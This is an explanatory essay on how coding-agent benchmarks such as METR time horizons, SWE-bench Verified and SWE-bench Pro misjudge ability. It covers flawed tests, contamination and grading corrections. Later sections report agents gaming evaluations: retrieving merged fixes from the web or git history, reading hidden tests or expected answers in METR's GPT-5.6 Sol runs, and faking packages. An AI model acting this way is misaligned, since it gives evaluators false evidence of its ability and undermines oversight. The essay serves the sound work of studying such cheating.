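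Many of these errors matter less for METR's original purpose of tracking progress. A suite that is too easy raises every model's horizon but leaves the growth rate about the same. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the trend, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, more than any one model's horizon. But a claim of human-level performance depends on the level a particular model has reached, so a reliable trend does little to support it.

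### Why a long horizon is not human-level competence

A 50 percent horizon of eight hours means that an agent fails half the time on tasks that take a person a working day. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) corrects the misreading that the agent works alone for eight hours. An employer would not consider an engineer who failed at half their assignments competent, though such an agent could still be very useful where its work is quick to check. Maintainers in the METR experiment took about three and a half minutes on average to judge a submission.

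The average also combines tasks the agent reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of all sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, while METR's curve would predict about 60 percent if the runs were independent. An agent that failed a task would therefore often fail it again if rerun.

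*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent runs a constant risk of failing for each minute of human work in a task. The 80 percent horizon would then be about 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, since log₂ 1.25 is 0.32. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, well above the actual 27. The model failed on short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict, perhaps because some of them required things it couldn't do at all.

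Even a long horizon at 80 or 99 percent success would describe performance only on the kind of work in the suite. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

METR has practical reasons for reporting the 50 percent point anyway. To measure a horizon at 99 percent success, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short and almost none of them broken. If 2 percent were broken, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99 percent. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The 50 percent point depends less on that assumption because it is closer to the middle of the data. The choice also makes little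 difference to the trend. In the original study, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50 percent horizons.

These are good reasons to choose 50 percent as a convenient point on the curve, but they don't make it a human standard. The calculation uses human attempts to set the length of each task and leaves out the failed ones, so a horizon doesn't compare the agent's success rate with people's.

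Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for their contractors, but they consider this figure artificially low because METR's pay scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks. Taken literally, it would mean that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in early 2025. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that imperfect data on people's success rates is a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed success rate of 50 or 80 percent, since people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. On that basis, it suggests that agents would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

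The argument is right that a fixed target can be unfair to agents. If only 40 percent of professionals finish a 20-hour task, an agent shouldn't need an 80 percent success rate to match them. But the data can't support a date if a large share of the human failures came from the way METR paid people. A better study would pay people to persist, then plot their success rate against task length next to the agent's. Suppose they solved 90 percent of the one-hour tasks and 70 percent of the eight-hour ones. An agent with the Opus 4.5 curve, at 71 and 43 percent, would be well below them at both lengths. If they solved only 60 and 30 percent, the same agent would be above them at both. Its time horizon would be 4 hours 49 minutes in either case.

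## Deciding whether a piece of software work is acceptable

To compare success rates, a tester needs a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. Most coding benchmarks use automated tests, which can pass a patch that leaves the problem unsolved or damages something else. This error, a *false acceptance*, makes the agent look better than it is. Tests can also fail a patch that does what the issue asked, and such a *false rejection* makes the agent look worse.

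### Tests written for one solution

Both errors are common in benchmarks built like SWE-bench, because the tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue. The developer wrote them to check that fix and had little reason to consider other solutions.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a false acceptance in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy failed to create an ordinary point and reported that its coordinates were imaginary. The human developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An agent called CodeStory made the program skip the check whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted imaginary coordinates in that mode, which none of the tests covered.

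OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a false rejection. In one task, the agent must change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it uses type hints (notes that state what kind of value a variable holds) when it draws diagrams. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the issue describing the task never mentions it. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check how its code behaves.

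Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that such grading is fair only when the task effectively forces the agent to make the same decisions as the original developer. They work for Tessl, a software vendor, but their argument doesn't depend on its products. A benchmark designer can meet this condition by adding the required names and interfaces to the task, as SWE-bench Pro does. This reduces false rejections, but it also leaves the agent fewer design decisions to make, so the benchmark tests less of what software engineers do.

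### Patches that pass but behave differently

Wang and colleagues measured false acceptance among 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three tools available by early 2025. To save effort, SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original pull request had changed, so they first ran all of each project's tests. An average of 7.8 percent of the passing patches failed a test that the human fix passes. Counting those patches as failures lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

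Running more of the developers' tests can't reveal a fault that no developer thought to test for. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which has a language model compare the human patch with the agent's patch and write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 29.6 percent of the passing patches.

A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One undecided case involved Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users tried to save certain figures. With the human fix, a reloaded figure still has its canvas, the object it is drawn on, but with the agent's fix it doesn't. The issue doesn't specify which behavior the user needs.

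From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 percent of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by 6.4 points (their abstract gives 6.2). The 11 percent figure counts every undecided patch as acceptable, and it would rise to about 31 percent if all the undecided patches were wrong. Better tests can narrow this range only after someone decides what the software should do.

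### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tasks with unfair tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1 percent for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks for this or other problems and drew the final 500 from the rest. Epoch AI was later confident that only 5 to 10 percent of the surviving tasks were flawed.

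OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found more. The company ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks:

- 35.5 percent had tests that enforce details of one implementation, as in the Pylint example.
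- 18.8 percent had tests for features that the description doesn't mention. In one SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives the description of only one.
- 5.1 percent had other flaws.

The 59.4 percent figure describes tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark if the 362 unaudited tasks have no such flaws. Even that share would limit scores to 83.6 percent if no agent could pass those tasks, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. Agents can pass some of them by guessing the expected detail or remembering it from training, and OpenAI found signs that models had remembered it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

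Five months later, in July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these inside its codebase, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five engineers examined each one and identified 249 as broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI summarizes the result as about 30 percent.

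The four main defects are tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, descriptions that point the agent toward the wrong behavior, and weak tests that let an incomplete solution pass. The first two resemble defects in SWE-bench Verified. Weak tests were the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and for 4.1 percent according to the agent-assisted review.

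The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27 to 34 percent of the tasks are broken, an agent that scores 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8 to 14 percent of the benchmark. Those passes could come from weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions, so knowing that a task is broken isn't enough to tell whether it lowers or raises a score.

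OpenAI conducted both audits. It sells models that the benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming its models' failures on faulty tasks. But it also found weak tests, which cast doubt on its models' successes. In the second audit, OpenAI closely reviewed only the 286 filtered tasks, so it would have missed flaws in the others. The engineers could also read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two counts are less independent than they look.

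Researchers outside the company have reached comparable figures. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge from each task's description and tests whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models flagged 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks as falling short of this standard. On Verified, the 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others.

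Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the strict requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. With the looser tests, 61 percent passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the original rejections were unfair. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, but Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound because some of those patches are probably wrong.

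The number of tasks counted as faulty also depends on the evidence an auditor requires. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed a task from SWE-bench Pro only if a public audit had released evidence about that task. It removed 113 of the 731 tasks, or 15 percent, about half of OpenAI's estimate.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can still reject a patch that fixes the bug and passes fair tests if it duplicates existing code or breaks the project's conventions. The 68 percent acceptance rate mentioned earlier, for 47 human patches, comes from a blind review that METR published in March 2026.

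The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. Two of them work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The main analysis uses the 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR asked them to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, and this favored the agents. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on the old code, but METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

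The agents' merge rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below their test score, or 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after adjustment for the 68 percent human rate. Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on roughly 58 percent of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged a patch on roughly 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches.

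The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. The mix of reasons varied by model. The merge rate was hardly higher for Claude Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many fewer of Opus 4's patches failed the tests and many more passed them with poor code. GPT-5 had considerably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did.

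The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer each reviewed patches for Sphinx and pytest, so the study can't show whether these differences come from the projects or the reviewers. The maintainers' strictness about small matters doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also counted a patch as successful if a maintainer considered it at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85 percent of the human patches met. By that standard, the agents' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores.

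The choice of standard can have a larger effect on a time horizon. METR estimated a 50 percent horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes using the benchmark's tests and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. METR trusts the direction of this difference more than its size, because SWE-bench Verified has too narrow a range of task lengths for a precise estimate.

METR doesn't interpret the results as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their patches. Better instructions might also fix many of the complaints about style. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and newer models may do better. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available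 at release.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches on 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. That seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's finding, but with 27 issues the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18 percent, and METR did not choose the issues at random. The two studies also tested different agents. Unfair tests account for a larger share of the strongest agents' failures than of weaker agents' failures, because the strongest agents solve most of the fair tasks.

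### Correcting a score for grading errors

A tester who knows how often the grading goes wrong can correct a pass rate for it. Let *t* be the share of valid patches that the tests accept, *f* the share of invalid patches that they accept, and θ the share of the agent's patches that are valid. The observed pass rate *p* combines both kinds of accepted patch:

p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the true rate:

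θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores assigned by language models. It works the same way for automated tests.

Suppose an agent passes 60 percent of its tasks, and the tests accept 95 percent of valid work and 30 percent of invalid work. The share of its work that is valid is then (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 46 percent. The table breaks down the 14-point difference for an agent that attempts 1,300 tasks.

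| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid patches | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Invalid patches | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 780 | 520 | 1,300 |

In this example, 30 percent of invalid patches pass (210 of 700), while 27 percent of passing patches are invalid (210 of 780). Only the first percentage, the false acceptance rate, belongs in the formula. Wang and colleagues' 11 percent is a share of passing patches. If every patch that failed their tests was invalid, the corresponding false acceptance rate would be about 13 percent.

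With these error rates, the raw score is too high for an agent whose true rate of valid work is below about 86 percent and too low for one above that. An agent whose work was valid 95 percent of the time would score about 92 percent. The errors also shrink the differences between agents. Two agents with true rates of 40 and 60 percent would score 13 points apart instead of 20.

To estimate *t* and *f*, a tester needs patches whose quality is already known. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), for example, collects a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones for each of 619 issues, so that researchers can see how well a set of tests separates the two. The incorrect patches have to resemble real mistakes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues check graders with an empty patch and with the human patch minus one line, which is an easy way to expose a weak test. But a grader that rejects an empty patch may still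 accept a patch based on a subtle misunderstanding, so using only these two kinds of patch would make *f* look too low.

**Uncertainty in the correction.** If experts label 100 valid and 100 invalid patches to estimate the two error rates, the 95 percent interval for the corrected score in the example is roughly 37 to 55 percent. The interval for the uncorrected score is narrower, about 57 to 63 percent, but doesn't contain the true rate. Most of the added uncertainty comes from *f*, so in this case the experts should label more invalid patches than valid ones. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for choosing how many of each to label.

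*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that correcting a pass rate for the tests' errors becomes unreliable when the tests barely distinguish good work from bad. If the tests accepted 80 percent of valid patches and 60 percent of invalid ones, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate would shift the corrected score by five points.

Error rates measured on one agent's patches may also not apply to another's. An agent trained to pass tests may produce invalid patches that pass unusually often. If the tests accepted 45 percent of its invalid patches instead of 30 percent, the same 60 percent score would correspond to a true rate of 30 percent.

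METR's adjustment is the formula with *f* set to zero, so it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject acceptable patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10 percent of bad patches, a merge rate of 34 percent would be corrected to about 41 percent instead of 50. The adjustment also assumes that all 47 human patches were acceptable, although some may have fallen short of the projects' current standards.

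### Other ways to judge the work

A tester can also replace or supplement the tests that came with the original fix. The four main alternatives find different faults.

| Method | Faults it can find | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests | Wrong results, whatever the design | Expert time to write them | Misses untested cases and poor structure |
| Rubrics | Duplicated code, poor structure, ignored conventions | Writing criteria and applying them | Favors the rubric author's preferred design |
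| Model judges | Faults visible in the material they receive | A few model calls per patch | Makes errors that vary with the model and instructions |
| Blind maintainer review | Anything that would stop the project from accepting the change | Hours of work by scarce experts | Reviewers disagree or guess who wrote the code |

Behavioral tests check what the software does for its user and ignore how the code does it. For the Pylint task, such a test would run the diagram tool on a file with type hints and look for the types in the diagram, so the name of the function wouldn't matter. Gorinova and colleagues recommend tests that check general properties or compare several independent implementations. But a test broad enough to accept every good solution may also accept bad ones. One of the tests that Claude loosened for Aggarwal and Hu accepts any absolute file path containing the word "pylint",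 including a wrong path in a temporary folder.

Even careful designers make mistakes in grading programs, and they tend to blame the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had agents rebuild old software from its specifications, reports 28 defects in the programs that graded the work. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers first blamed the model in all but one case. They solved each case exactly as the specification instructed, measured the remaining error, and found that some of their thresholds were impossible to reach.

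Rubrics can cover qualities that tests don't measure. A grader might check whether the patch reuses existing code or whether new components follow the project's conventions. Weighted scores, such as FrontierCode's, need care because a patch that deletes customers' data could earn nine points out of ten for clear names and tidy structure. Some criteria must therefore be requirements that every acceptable patch meets. A rubric can also be too narrow if its author describes one good solution in detail and marks down all the others.

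Model judges are cheap enough to run on every patch, but their error rates differ. Aggarwal and Hu tested two judges on tasks with known answers. Claude found 89 percent of the unfair tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the fair ones, while GPT found 94 percent and wrongly flagged 18 percent. Requiring both to agree gave the same result as using Claude alone. These tasks were clear cases, and the judges were assessing tests, so the rates don't show how well either model would judge patches. Running the same judges a second time changed the verdict on 6 of 138 tasks.

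A language model can also write a program that does the grading. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared such programs with official verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With one model in eight harnesses, agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.72. When the programs ran, most of their mistakes were rejections of correct work. A model judge of either kind may also misread an issue the same way the agent did, especially if both come from the same developer. The judge would then approve the agent's mistake.

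Maintainers are the best judges of whether their project would want a change, but there are few of them. METR's four maintainers covered only three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Their opinion of a patch can also depend on whether they think a person or an AI wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers sometimes close a pull request because they oppose AI-written code on principle, or give no reason except that it looks AI-generated. Hiding the source reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a maintainer may recognize an AI model's style or remember the human fix.

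A practical way to combine the methods is to run behavioral tests on every patch, then give blind reviewers one random sample of the passing patches and another of the failing ones. In the example with 1,300 tasks, reviewers who looked at 100 of each would find that about 73 percent of the passing patches and 6 percent of the failing ones were valid. Weighting these by the pass and fail rates gives 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.06, or 46 percent again. The margin of error is about 6 points instead of 9, and the tester doesn't have to use error rates measured on another agent.

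The reviewers should judge human attempts at the same tasks in the same way, because the tests' error rates may differ between people and agents. Suppose engineers and the agent both pass 60 percent of the tasks, but the tests accept 10 percent of the engineers' invalid patches and 30 percent of the agent's. If the tests accept 95 percent of valid patches from both, the engineers produced valid patches for 59 percent of the tasks and the agent for 46 percent, a difference that a developer would miss by comparing only the pass rates.

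## Ruling out other reasons for a high score

A patch that a maintainer would merge doesn't prove that the agent worked out the solution. The agent may have seen the fix during training, read it in the issue or found it on the web. A high score can also come from tampering with the scoring, an unusually good harness or a large budget. A tester has to check for each of these separately, because fixing one problem usually doesn't fix the others.

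### Remembered solutions

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Tasks from open-source projects are especially exposed because developers train models on the same public code. A model that has seen a fix may reproduce it without understanding the bug. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the human screening behind SWE-bench Verified couldn't prevent contamination, since the tasks, fixes and tests were public afterwards and could enter training data.

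One way to detect contamination is to ask a model for details it couldn't work out from the question. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions. Another model judged how much task-specific information the answers contained. All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 gave one exact fix after seeing a short piece of the description. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, including line numbers.

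OpenAI published examples of tasks that models remembered, but not the share that each model remembered. The audit proves that contamination exists but doesn't show how much it raises scores, and a model that recalls a fix under questioning may not use it in ordinary work. A better hint about the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, or 6.2 percent of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the issue doesn't mention, and no engineer could have known it when the issue was open because it didn't exist yet. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from Django's release notes.

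Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for contamination by comparing familiar tasks with less familiar ones. They gave ten models an issue and the name of the project, without any code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the best reported result on seven other popular Python projects was 53 percent. The difference remained when they left out issues that mention the file. Accuracy was also lower on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects themselves, which suggests that the models remembered specific tasks as well as the codebases.

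In another test, Liang and colleagues showed eight models the code just before each fix and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7 to 31.6 percent of tasks. These percentages may overstate memorization, because a model can sometimes guess a short change, and the researchers didn't run this test on unfamiliar code for comparison.

**Disguised codebases.** Naming the right file is only indirect evidence about a pass rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, 2026) tested pass rates directly by disguising the codebases in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote passages near the bug without changing what the code does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4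 percentage points. The largest drop was for a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming alone lowered the pass rate of each of the other three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

A disguise could also make the tasks harder, since good names help anyone who reads code. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.3 percent of them with or without the disguise, but that is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes when the tasks were disguised. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The drops on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come both from the model no longer recognizing tasks it had memorized and from unfamiliar names making the code harder to read.

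Contamination has also turned up in newer models and benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether models working on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 mentioned rules that appear only in the hidden tests. According to an automatic judge, Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on nine tasks and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on one. The study also ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on versions of them with slightly different requirements or starting code. Its pass rate fell from 83.8 percent on the original tasks to 68.0 percent on the changed ones, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Without human results on both versions, the study can't rule out that the changed tasks are harder.

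*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculated the scores of four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant. It marked a task as wrong if the model had written out the task and its answer without being shown the task. The average score of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 percent to 68.6 percent, which moved it from first place to last. It had written out 96 percent of HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems, with the reference solutions. The corrected scores are minimums, because a model could have solved many of the leaked problems even if it had never seen them.

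Testers can avoid most contamination by using tasks newer than the training data, but this leaves few tasks to choose from. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports training cutoffs as late as June 2026 for current models, which leaves only a few months of usable tasks. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources it examined. Comparing older and newer tasks can also give false reassurance. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) found that pass rates on data-science tasks were only 3.5 percent lower on average for questions posted after June 2024, and that the ranking of 16 models barely changed. But the training data of some of those models, such as GPT-5.4, probably extends past that date, so they may have been trained on the newer questions too.

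Testers can also write their own tasks and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this even though expert authors are expensive. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for unfair tests. For public tasks, a benchmark's creators can add a *canary string*, a unique marker that lets developers filter the files out of training data. This works only if developers filter for the marker and nobody copies the tasks without it.

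### Solutions given away in the issue

Someone who reports a bug may also suggest a fix, and an agent that copies it can pass the tests without diagnosing the bug. To find such cases, a reviewer has to compare each issue with the fix. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this in *SWE-Bench+* for 251 passing patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4, which led the SWE-bench leaderboard at the time. For 82 of them (32.7 percent), the issue or its comments contained the solution, and one SymPy issue included the exact patch.

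The agent's score fell from 12.47 to 3.97 percent after Aleithan and colleagues excluded 82 patches whose solutions had been given away and others that had passed because of weak tests. The giveaways account for 3.6 points of that fall. Their number may overstate the problem for the standard form of the task, which doesn't show the agent the comments. Solutions were also available for 37 of the 112 patches that passed on SWE-bench Verified, whose screening was not designed to find giveaways.

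Tasks that include a suggested fix are realistic, since a human engineer would use the suggestion too. But they test whether an agent can apply a fix, which is much easier than finding one.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) removed giveaways as part of a general repair of SWE-Bench Pro. They rewrote 18 descriptions and discarded four tasks. One description had named the error-handling block to change and the function containing it. The new version specifies only the errors the software must report. To check the rewrites, the team asked an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix to solve the task from the new description.

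Across all kinds of defects, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. At METR's figure of $144 an hour for expert work, the review would cost about $58,000. To make the tests fair, the team also added missing requirements to 119 descriptions, which again leaves the agent less to decide.

### Retrieved solutions

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may be able to look it up. Benchmarks like SWE-bench use bugs that developers have already fixed, so the fix is on GitHub and sometimes in the copy of the project's history that comes with the task. A tester can detect this by reading the log of the agent's actions, or by blocking access to those sources and running the benchmark again.

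In June 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding model, used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro at the highest effort setting. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that the auditor, which was not told which runs had passed, classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. In 57 percent of all runs, Opus had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web, and in 9 percent it had found the fix in the project's history.

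Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Opus had retrieved the fix for about 55 percent of all tasks (63 percent of the 87.1 percent it passed), but it lost only 14 points without access to the answers, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks anyway.

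Cursor competes with Anthropic and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in these results. But its own model's score fell the most, so bias is unlikely to explain them. Dan and colleagues also report supporting evidence. They found that an unnamed frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of them after they blocked the site. The 114 lost tasks are 15.6 percent of the benchmark, close to Cursor's figure for Opus 4.8.

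How much retrieval raises a score varies widely. Jain reports a difference of less than one point for the older Opus 4.6 and concludes that newer models retrieve answers far more often. However, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro when only the future project history was missing. Dan and colleagues also found that Opus 5, although newer than Opus 4.8, contacted code-hosting sites in only 5 percent of its runs. Instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Jain saw more attempts to retrieve answers when the agent was told to keep working without stopping, and *Dissecting model behavior* measured a much larger effect when models were told to inspect the history.

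**When looking things up is legitimate.** Engineers often check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and copying that fix into their own version may be the best solution. An agent that does this in real work deserves credit, so Jain accepts open access in tests of how well agents use a codebase's surroundings.

On most real tasks, the fix doesn't exist yet when the engineer starts. For a claim about solving new problems, a fair rule would allow everything that was available when the issue was open and exclude everything that appeared later. This rule is hard to enforce on the live web, where a documentation page may describe the fixed version. Installed software can also reveal that a fix exists. In one task about jq, a program for processing data, an agent tried to reproduce the bug using a copy of jq that already included the fix. It inferred that the bug had been solved and went looking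 for the answer.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed from its task environments the commit history that postdates each task. But the problem is common. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found leaked history or web access to solutions in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used. Blocking the web has a bigger drawback than removing history, because it also cuts the agent off from documentation and packages that it may legitimately need. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model while the agent works, and they found that agents sometimes faked a package they couldn't download. Private codebases avoid this trade-off because the agent can have open web access without finding the fix.

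Blocking access to the fixes also doesn't stop a model from remembering them. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes in their benchmark are older than the models they tested, so a model could still have learned them in training. A tester shouldn't add up the score drops from different studies, because the effects overlap when a model both remembers a fix and looks it up.

### Exploiting the scorer

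An agent can also get a passing grade by exploiting the test itself. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Testers check the run records for cheating, but any cheating they miss still raises the score.

METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or found hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

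| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way a tester scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of about 20 hours each. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 60 percent (three of five) if the tester discards those runs. The 50 percent horizon is probably below 20 hours with the first method and probably above 20 hours with the other two. METR's suite has few tasks longer than that, so there is little other data to limit how high the estimate goes.

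METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It thinks the model's software and research abilities aren't far beyond its rivals', partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

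Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a claim that an agent can do an engineer's job, because an employer who receives a faked result doesn't have the software they asked for. But this method can underestimate the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of the same tasks honestly. Someone assessing whether a model could be dangerous may therefore need a higher estimate as well. Counting the cheating runs as successes isn't a good way to get one, because finding a flaw in a test is a different skill from completing 20 hours of engineering.

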